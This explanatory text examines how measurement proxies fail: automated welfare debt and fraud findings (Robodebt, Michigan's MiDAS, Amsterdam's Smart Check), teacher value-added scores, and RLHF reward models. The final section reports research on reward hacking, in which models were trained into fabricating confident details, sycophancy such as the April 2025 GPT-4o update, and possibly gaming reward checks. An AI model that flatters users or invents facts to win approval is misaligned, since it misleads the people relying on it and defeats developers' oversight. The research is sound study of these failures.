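Members of a review tribunal set aside some debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. According to the Royal Commission, the department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the decisions. In November 2019, as part of the settlement of Amato's case, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax-office income was not enough to establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone that month.

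By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government agreed to cancel the debts, refund the money and pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He said one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation, and he would not infer what officials knew merely from the harm they had caused. The department had been less careful with recipients, since its penalty presumed that they had failed to report a change in income.

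The Royal Commission then uncovered better evidence of what officials knew, including internal legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Two former group members used the new documents to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found, in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not.

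In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement, which provides A$475 million in compensation. Under the settlement, most people can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The fixed payment is A$1,750 for those who repaid money they did not owe, and A$1,000 for certain others who can show that the debt claim harmed them. About 125,000 people have registered (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). As of October 2026, the law firm running the scheme expected to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

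### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and treated mismatched records as evidence of fraud. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases automatically. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agency also ran it on claims from as far back as 2007.

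*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court decision, sets out the claimants' account of how MiDAS worked. When other records conflicted with a claim, the software sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud. It also spread wages evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked for a month and then claimed benefits could seem to have hidden earnings. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed large fines automatically.

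*State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (Michigan Public, 2017) reported that an initial state review found an error rate of 93 percent among findings that no person had reviewed. The agency then completed a wider review of 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and announced $20.8 million in refunds, according to *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that 40,195 of the cases were decided by computer alone, and 85 percent of those findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two error rates does not show exactly how many errors they prevented.

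The University of Michigan's STPP programme (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. Claimants brought a class action in 2015. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in early 2024.

### Reasoning from an effect to its cause

In a causal diagram, a mismatch between a claimant's reports and an employer's would have several arrows running into it:

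- Timing: the two reports cover different periods, as in Mia's case.
- An employer's mistake: the employer gives the wrong amount or the wrong dates.
- A claimant's mistake: someone with irregular shifts adds up the wrong fortnight's pay.
- An agency's mistake: Robodebt sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same wages twice.
- Intent: the claimant hides earnings.

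A mismatch doesn't show that someone has probably hidden earnings, even though hiding earnings usually causes one, because honest people may cause mismatches just as readily. Whiteford's figures suggest that comparing reported pay with an annual average would produce a mismatch for nearly everyone with earnings, so a mismatch found this way is very weak evidence of dishonesty.

Both agencies wrongly treated a missing reply as confirmation of the debt or fraud, although people also fail to reply because they have moved, do not understand the letter or never received it. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

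### Why most flagged claims can be honest

Even a much better warning sign can point mostly at honest people if fraud is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a system flags 90 percent of the frauds and 5 percent of the honest claims. It flags 90 of the 100 frauds and 495 of the 9,900 honest claims. The chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is

P(fraud | flag) = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15 percent.

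The system sorts 95 percent of all claims correctly, yet 85 percent of the people it flags are honest. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of all claims that are fraudulent, is low. The 85 percent matches the error rate in Michigan's computer-decided cases only by coincidence, since nobody knows what share of the state's claims were fraudulent.

| Claims that are fraudulent | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Flagged claims that are fraudulent |
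|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |

Catching every fraud would barely change the share of flagged people who are honest. Reducing false alarms would lower it much more, but even if only 1 percent of honest claims were flagged, slightly more than half of the people flagged would be honest.

A flag becomes much more useful when an investigator gathers new evidence. Suppose that investigators confirm 90 percent of the flagged frauds and wrongly classify 5 percent of the flagged honest claims as fraud. They will then have 81 real frauds and about 25 honest claims among their confirmed cases, so about 77 percent of those cases will be fraudulent. The second check helps only if it can catch the mistakes of the first. Running Mia's annual total through another program would produce the same false debt, but checking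 her payslips would show that the debt was false. The old Australian reviews included this second step, and Robodebt largely removed it.

### Incorrect claims as a label for fraud

Fraud and honest error differ in intent but can leave the same payment record, which makes fraud a difficult label for a machine-learning model. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud, which mixed deliberate lies with honest mistakes. Investigations later found that the department's model made more errors for some age and disability groups than for others.

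A hypothetical example shows how the label could contribute to such differences. Suppose 1,000 people have simple claims and another 1,000 have complicated ones, perhaps because a disability brings extra payments and forms. Each group has 10 frauds, but the first has 20 honest mistakes and the second has 60. A model that predicts inaccuracies correctly will give the groups average risks of 3 and 7 percent. If the department treats these as fraud scores, it will suspect the second group more than twice as much, although fraud is equally common in both.

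The label would suit a department that only wanted to correct its payments, because an overpayment costs the same whether the claimant lied or made a mistake.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair system

Amsterdam set out to build a model that would select welfare applications for investigation more fairly than caseworkers did. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project in 2025. The model, called Smart Check, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous applications. The city left out nationality, gender and postcode, and chose a readable model similar to the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

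Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so its labels were selective. Like arrest data, they reflected officials' choices about whom to investigate.

In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, even though nationality was not an input. Amsterdam changed the weights of the training cases until this gap had nearly disappeared. But when the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. The model also didn't improve on caseworkers as the city had hoped, and the city abandoned it later that year.

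The pilot shows that a correction that works on old cases may not work for new applicants. It does not show that fair selection is impossible, since it tested only one model in one city on a fairly small number of applications. The tests also could not have detected bias in the investigators' conclusions, because they counted a flag as wrong if investigators found nothing.

### The case for automated checks

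Governments have reasons to automate these checks. Australian staff could review only about 20,000 files a year, while comparing records produced hundreds of thousands of discrepancies. Some of those discrepancies reflected overpayments. About 202,000 people in the 2021 class action received nothing from the settlement because the department had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. Matching records could therefore help find real debts when someone then checked actual pay.

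Robodebt is poor evidence that automation saves money. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly through Robodebt. The Royal Commission found that the department had overestimated the number of debts and their average size. The department had assumed that unreviewed discrepancies would yield large sums, but staff had already picked out the most promising files and had probably found most of the money. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer questions. On top of the refunds, the government has agreed to pay up to A$660.5 million under the two settlements, including legal and administrative costs.

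The royal commissioner also wrote that the evidence before her showed welfare fraud to be "miniscule", which undercuts ministers' claims that the scheme was a defence against cheats. Losses may be larger elsewhere. In 2024 the British department defended its model to *The Guardian* as a reasonable response to an estimated £8 billion a year lost to fraud and error, and said that staff always made the final decision. That total includes mistakes as well as fraud, so it does not show how much fraud there was for the model to find. Human involvement is not a sufficient safeguard, since 44 percent of Michigan's findings were wrong even when staff had taken part.

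Amsterdam reasoned that caseworkers have prejudices, and that a city can at least measure and adjust a model's errors before using it widely. The pilot supports the claim about measurement, because the city found the new bias and stopped. It gives less support to the hope that a model will select people more fairly than caseworkers do.

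## Test-score gains as a measure of teaching

Many American school districts have judged teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improve, and some have dismissed teachers whose pupils improved too little. The construct is good teaching, and the proxy is a *value-added score*, a statistical estimate of the teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. The score may not isolate that effect, because results also depend on pupils' homes, their classmates and luck. Even a perfect estimate could leave out much of what makes a teacher good.

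### How a value-added model works

Average test results are a poor guide to teaching because some teachers start the year with stronger pupils. A value-added model therefore compares each pupil's score with the score one would expect from earlier results and background. Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, give a basic version, which in simplified notation is

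Y = αY₀ + βX + u + e.

A value-added model predicts each pupil's score at the end of the year from the same pupil's score a year earlier and from recorded facts such as poverty, disability and whether the pupil is still learning English. It estimates from the data how much weight to give each of these, then subtracts the predicted score from the actual one. The difference combines the teacher's effect, which the model treats as the same for everyone in the class, with whatever else affected that pupil. In the simplest version, a teacher's value-added score is the average of these differences across her pupils.

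Suppose the model predicts an average of 60 points for each of two classes with the same earlier scores and backgrounds. Ms. Lee's class averages 64 and Mr. Ortiz's averages 60, so her rating is 4 points higher. But perhaps ambitious parents asked the school for Ms. Lee and paid for tutors, who raised the class average by 4 points. The two teachers would then be equally good, and the parents' ambition would be a confounder.

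The remainder equals the teacher's effect only if, among pupils with the same earlier scores and recorded background, nothing else that affects their progress influences which teacher they get. But schools do consider other things when they assign pupils, and may, for example, listen to parents or send restless children to a teacher who is good with them.

### Next year's teachers and pupils' height

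In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein tested this assumption with a placebo test, which looks for an effect that cannot exist. Bitler and colleagues describe how he checked whether pupils' future teachers appeared to affect their current gains. A fifth-grade teacher cannot raise her pupils' fourth-grade scores, but several common models produced statistically significant estimates of such effects. A likely reason is that schools assign pupils to next year's classes partly by their progress, in ways the models do not fully adjust for.

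Rothstein's test is evidence of sorting, but it does not show how badly sorting distorts the scores. When Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger randomly assigned teachers to classes within Los Angeles schools, the teachers' ordinary value-added scores predicted their students' test results with little bias.

Bitler and colleagues tested for another effect that teachers could not have. New York City's schools measured pupils' height every year, so the researchers replaced test scores with height in an ordinary value-added model. The records covered more than 360,000 pupils in the fourth and fifth grades between 2007 and 2010. A fourth-grade teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to make pupils about two thirds of an inch taller.

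| | Height | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent effect of a teacher one standard deviation above average, fourth grade | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Schools that appeared to sort fourth-graders into classes by the previous year's result | 10% | 65% |
| Correlation between the same teacher's effects in successive years | −0.17 to 0.00 | 0.44 to 0.59 |

The effects in the first row are in standard deviations of pupils' heights or scores. Lasting sorting of pupils to teachers cannot explain the result for height, because a teacher who regularly received fast-growing children would have a high estimated effect on height year after year. Some sorting within a single year remains possible.

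Chance differences between pupils explain only a small part of the 0.22 apparent effect on height. Bitler and colleagues randomly shuffled pupils among teachers 499 times, keeping the number of pupils per teacher the same, and the apparent effect averaged only about 0.05. Most of the 0.22 must therefore come from something that affected whole classes in a given year. Perhaps one class was measured with shoes on. Similarly, a dog barking outside the room all morning could affect a whole class's maths scores.

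Statisticians allow for such accidents by moving each teacher's estimate towards the average. The share of the estimate that they should keep is

T / (T + C + P/n),

where T is the variance of teachers' lasting effects (the square of their standard deviation), C the variance of one-year class effects, P the variance among pupils and n the number of pupils. Suppose T and C are both 0.02, P is 0.2 and a class has 20 pupils. The share is then 0.02 / 0.05, or 40 percent, so a teacher whose class does 0.30 better than predicted should get a score of 0.12. But a model with one year of data cannot distinguish T from C. If it counts both as the teacher's effect, it keeps 80 percent and gives her 0.24.

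When Bitler and colleagues used several years of classes to separate the two, the teacher effects on height fell to zero or to no more than chance would produce. The effects on maths and English shrank but remained, at roughly 0.09 to 0.20. Districts seldom use this kind of model, partly because it averages away real changes, such as a teacher's improvement since last year. It also cannot remove sorting that repeats every year, and a third of the New York schools appeared to give particular teachers pupils of similar maths ability year after year.

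### What happens when a teacher leaves

To measure the damage from sorting, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, studied what happened to a school's results when teachers came and went. They had scores for more than 2.5 million pupils in New York City and tax records for most of their parents. They defined *forecast bias* as

B = 1 − λ,

where λ is how far test scores would actually rise if pupils were randomly given a teacher whose value-added score was one unit higher.

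Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size. A teacher with a score of 0.30 leaves, and one with a score of zero replaces her, so the grade's average teacher score falls by 0.10. If the next year's test results fall by 0.10, λ is 1 and there is no forecast bias. If they fall by 0.085, λ is 0.85 and the bias is 15 percent.

Chetty and colleagues estimated a bias of 2.6 percent, with an upper limit of 9.1 percent, but the bias exceeded 40 percent in models that left out pupils' earlier scores. Earlier scores therefore seem to capture most of the sorting that matters, provided that teachers' moves are unrelated to changes in the pupils a school receives. Chetty and colleagues also found that richer families were hardly more likely to get better teachers. *A Framework for Using Value-Added in Regressions* (2021) reports that sorting is much stronger between whole classes and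 school years than between individual pupils, so comparing individuals can understate it.

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got almost the same main result. But he found that when the average value-added score of a grade's teachers rose by one unit, the incoming pupils' scores from the previous year were 0.144 higher. The new teachers could not have affected those earlier scores, so schools that gained better teachers seemed to be gaining better-prepared pupils too. After adjusting for the change in pupils, Rothstein estimated the forecast bias at around 15 percent.

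In a reply with the same title, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) attributed the result to a flaw in the placebo test. If a teacher moves from third to fourth grade in the same school, she may teach the same children twice. Good luck on the third-grade test then raises both the children's earlier scores and her value-added score. In New York, leaving out teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before cut the link between value-added and earlier scores from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052, without significantly changing the estimate of forecast bias.

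This probably explains much of the link, but Rothstein found a similar link when he replaced earlier scores with facts such as poverty and race, which luck on a test doesn't affect. Chetty and colleagues found no such link with parents' characteristics in New York. The remaining disagreement about the average is fairly small, since estimates on both sides imply that at least 86 percent of a difference in value-added scores reflects a real effect on test scores.

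The errors for individual teachers can still be large. If sorting bias is unrelated to teachers' true effects and has variance S, then

λ = T / (T + S).

With λ at 0.85, S is about 18 percent of T. Taking square roots, the standard deviation of the bias is about 42 percent as large as that of teachers' true effects. Rothstein's range of 10 to 35 percent for the variance corresponds to about a third to three fifths for the standard deviation. Chetty and colleagues agree that forecast bias does not measure these errors, which could be larger than Rothstein suggests. A district can use the forecast to estimate how much pupils would gain on average if it replaced its lowest-scoring teachers, but a teacher facing dismissal needs to know the error in her own score.

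### From test gains to good teaching

A teacher could raise scores by drilling pupils in test questions they will never need again. To check whether gains reflected more than this, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, followed pupils into adulthood. Those who had teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. According to an earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), having a teacher one standard deviation higher in value-added for a single grade raised earnings at age 28 by about 1 percent. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one would raise a class's combined lifetime income by more than $250,000 in present value. If the effect is causal, that figure is a strong argument for acting on value-added scores.

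Rothstein questions the evidence that teachers who raise test scores also improve pupils' long-term outcomes. When he controlled for differences between teachers' pupils, the estimated long-term effects in North Carolina shrank by 33 to 80 percent, depending on the outcome. In the comparison based on teachers' moves, none of the effects was statistically significant after he controlled for changes in pupils. Chetty and colleagues object to these controls and add that the North Carolina sample is too small to rule out effects as large as those in New York. The evidence favours some lasting benefit, but its size remains in dispute.

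Teachers also affect outcomes that tests don't measure. Gershenson (2019), in *Linking Teacher Quality, Student Attendance, and Student Achievement*, found that primary school teachers in North Carolina affected how often their pupils were absent, but those who raised test scores did not necessarily improve attendance. A rating based only on scores gives no credit to a teacher who mainly improves attendance.

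The link between scores and later success could also weaken once teachers' jobs depend on them. The New York tests date from 1989 to 2009, mostly before districts used value-added scores to dismiss teachers. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that high stakes could change teachers' behaviour and make the scores less informative.

### Dismissals in Washington and Houston

Washington, D.C., was one of the first districts to dismiss teachers under such a system, and in July 2010 it dismissed 165 for poor ratings. Value-added scores made up half the rating for teachers of tested grades and subjects. Most teachers taught untested grades or subjects, and their ratings depended mainly on classroom observations.

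In the 2011–12 school year, Houston began using value-added scores that it bought from the software company SAS, whose system is called EVAAS. As Jacobs and Wallach explain, the main EVAAS model treats each teacher as average until there is evidence otherwise. It attributes the difference between a pupil's score and the average to the pupil's present and past teachers, apart from random error, and it assumes that test scores fully capture a teacher's effectiveness.

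According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), pupil performance counted for half of a Houston teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The school district divided each teacher's EVAAS score by its standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty, and defined teachers at −2 or below as ineffective. Suppose two teachers' classes both fall 3 points short of expected growth. If their standard errors are 2 and 1.2, their ratings are −1.5 and −2.5, and only the second teacher is rated ineffective. The rating partly reflects how much data the school district has on a teacher, not just how well she teaches.

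In 2012 Houston set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of the next few years, 20 to 25 percent of the teachers rated ineffective left. The local union and nine teachers sued in 2014. The academic dispute continued in court, with Friedman as an expert for the district and Rothstein for the teachers.

SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. Neither the teachers nor the union's expert, who had far more access, could reproduce them. Houston also told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's score. The judge compared this to an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested. In May 2017 he ruled that the claim of unfair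 procedure could go ahead, because teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

He rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and Rothstein himself had agreed that there was fairly good evidence linking EVAAS scores to teachers' effects on tests. The teachers won on whether they could check the calculation, not on whether a correctly calculated score measures good teaching.

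The two sides settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). According to the national teachers' union AFT, Houston agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. Houston had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

In 2015–16, 36 of the 46 states with new evaluation systems used value-added scores or similar measures of pupils' progress, according to Bitler and colleagues. In December 2015, a new education law ended federal pressure to use such measures, and practice now varies by state. A 2024 New York law lets districts remove test scores from teachers' evaluations and gives them until 2032 to change their systems. Tennessee, which also buys its scores from SAS, still counted them in 2025.

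## Human approval as a measure of a good answer

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. Approval is a proxy for the quality of an answer, but it also depends on how long, confident, neat and agreeable the answer is. Because a language model writes new answers, rather than ranking existing pages as a search engine does, training can lead it to produce whatever raters reward.

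### From choices to a reward score

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out in a form equivalent to

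P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If 73 of 100 people prefer A, the scores that fit best differ by 1. Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 3 means that 95 percent prefer A.

The formula does not include the reasons people prefer an answer. Suppose A is a wrong but confident answer about a medicine, and B is a correct but hesitant one. If correctness is worth 2 points to raters and confidence is worth 3, A leads by 1 point and 73 percent of raters choose it. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the wrong answer higher.

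The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the last stage, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model differs more from the version they started with.

### What raters reward besides quality

Research before 2025 found that reward models favour long answers, and that people overestimate the accuracy of assertive answers and prefer answers that agree with them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) summarize this work in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and also analyze 29,347 answers that 1,396 people rated in late 2023. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating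 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.9 points higher. People also perceived longer answers as more factual. But longer answers may contain more information, so these figures do not isolate the effect of length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness separately. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one of these features, then rewrite them again to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. For each feature, three people compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs. The rankings from four reward models differed from the majority's choice in 39 percent of comparisons on average. The rate was 13 percent for list formatting, which people also liked, but more than 50 percent for jargon and vagueness.

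The reward models may have exaggerated weak patterns in their training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people chose the answer with jargon 54 percent of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's choices (0.36). The reward model therefore adds its own error to the raters' biases.

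Recent evidence that raters reward agreement is weaker. People in the rewriting experiment chose the flattering version only about half the time. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that raters in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, most strongly favoured wordy answers, and that agreeing with a user who was wrong made almost no difference to their choices. Raters in such studies often read flattery aimed at somebody else, and they might respond differently if it were aimed at them.

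A confident tone can earn a false answer a high score. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against reward models built on two open model families, Qwen and Llama. They then asked the models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, and separately asked ordinary factual questions. The first figure in each cell is for a Qwen language model and the second is for a Llama one.

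| Reward model used in training | Invented details about things that do not exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 83%, 95% | 10%, 21% |
| Built on Qwen | 97%, 100% | 10%, 10% |
| Built on Llama | 17%, 30% | 67%, 98% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details than to honest uncertainty, and the language models learned to invent such details. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and the language models learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Neither reward model gave higher scores for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and the language models' tendency to agree barely changed in training. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this tendency would grow if a reward model did score agreement higher.

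### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, may be an example of this. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

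The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the new signal and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each contributed to the flattery.

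OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing the new signal had rewarded. A more flattering model could do better on both the trial and the signal without being more helpful.

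Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when user metrics looked good, to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be harder to win through flattery, but it is still a form of approval.

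### Why optimization breaks a proxy that was sound

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes," an observation that became known as *Goodhart's law*. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model gives a good answer 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent, and a bad but impressive one 2 percent. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 3, 1 and 4.

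Before training, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.83, because the bad answer is so rare. Training with a penalty for drift changes the probabilities according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward),

where k is larger the harder the training pushes.

| k | Good | Mediocre | Bad but impressive | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 2.0 | 0.74 |
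| 1 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 2.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 76% | 1% | 23% | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 3.7 | 0.55 |

Light optimization against a reward model mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, which the reward model ranks correctly. If the optimization is stronger, bad answers that the reward model scores higher replace good ones, so quality falls while the reward keeps rising.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail when it is optimized. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies them to reward models.

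- Regressional: selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. If a score is quality plus random noise and both vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better.
- Extremal: the highest scores lie where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but a language model can write answers far longer than any that raters saw.
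- Causal: changing the proxy does not change the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims manipulates the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial manipulation. In 2026, Wang and colleagues looked for similar behavior by checking answers whenever two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount. They found 3.7 percent more answers than expected just below that threshold, compared with 0.1 percent more when answers were checked at random. The difference could be due to chance.

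### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as training pushes harder. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the raters. Its choices trained smaller reward models, which the researchers then used to select or train answers. In one method, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. If d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, true quality relative to the start was close to

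quality = d(α − βd),

where α reflects the early gains and β the later damage. Quality peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at d = α / β. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with the formula d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. The experiment covers only the gap between raters and a reward model, because the "true" quality was itself a model's score. It cannot show how far raters' own choices depart from what is good.

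Later work found that quality need not fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that if a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so choosing the top answer does no harm. Rare, large errors matter most. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

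In Wang and colleagues' experiments, quality levelled off instead of collapsing, although 41 to 66 percent of the final gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. They attribute the plateau to the penalty for drift, but Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty helped no more than stopping training earlier. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model, deteriorate in a similar way.

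### Separating style from quality

Developers can try to train a reward model to ignore features that win approval without adding quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the answer people had rejected was given one of five such features, so that the model would learn to link the feature with rejected answers. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon but only 3 for length, and it rose by about 4 for flattery.

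The reward models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did, and the new training widened that gap. The researchers treat this as overcorrection because they judge the models against human choices. If people choose flattering answers too often, a reward model that chooses them less often may be a better measure of quality.

This kind of repair works only on features that developers think to include. Wang and colleagues removed formatting, summaries, disclaimers and other known habits from answers and scored them again. These habits accounted for only 6 to 30 percent of the reward gained without a matching gain in quality, and counting length as well brought the total to at most half.

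Broader corrections did not always help. The table shows how often language-model judges preferred a model's answers after this training to its answers before it.

| Correction during training | Judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |
| Random checks of 20 percent of answers | 71.4% |
| Checks when two reward models disagreed | 73.1% |

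The checks replaced an answer's score with one from stronger reward models and penalized answers that the original reward model had greatly overrated. Developers did not need a list of suspect features to use these checks, but they needed a better judge than the original model, and they may not have one for difficult questions.

A follow-up by partly the same team, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested whether developers can predict the effects of a repair. The prediction is that

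change in a feature ∝ cov(feature, change in reward),

so headings should become more common if answers with more headings gain from the repair. This gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which the forecasts were consistent. The test left out two repairs that raised the reward for summaries and lowered it for headings, because answers became so long that 30 and 48 percent of them hit the length limit. Quality was harder to forecast. The predicted order of the repairs was almost right for the first 30 training steps, but by step 200 the order had reversed for the experimental edits, though not for real upgrades of the reward model. A short trial can therefore favour the wrong repair.

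### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often ask a language model to choose the better answer. The model's choice is then a proxy for a person's choice, which is itself a proxy for quality.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, use Jacobs and Wallach's kinds of validity to examine language models used as judges. The main evidence for these judges is their agreement with human ratings, but those ratings are often a weak standard. In one popular test of summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later studies gave language models different definitions of fluency or none, used other scales, and still treated the human ratings as the right answers.

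Judges also have poor discriminant validity because they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Their choices can depend on the order of the answers, and adding an apology to a harmful answer can lead a safety judge to label it harmless. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, three then-leading commercial models chose flattering answers 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose them about half the time. Developers who used such a judge to test for flattery could easily miss it.

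Judges also tend to favour models from their own family. Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored their own family's answers 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher, but that training did not exploit this bias further. The bias may therefore distort comparisons between companies' models more than it distorts training. The study's two main judges agreed with the experiment's measure of quality on about 86 percent of pairs, but that measure also came from language models, so the agreement could partly reflect shared preferences.

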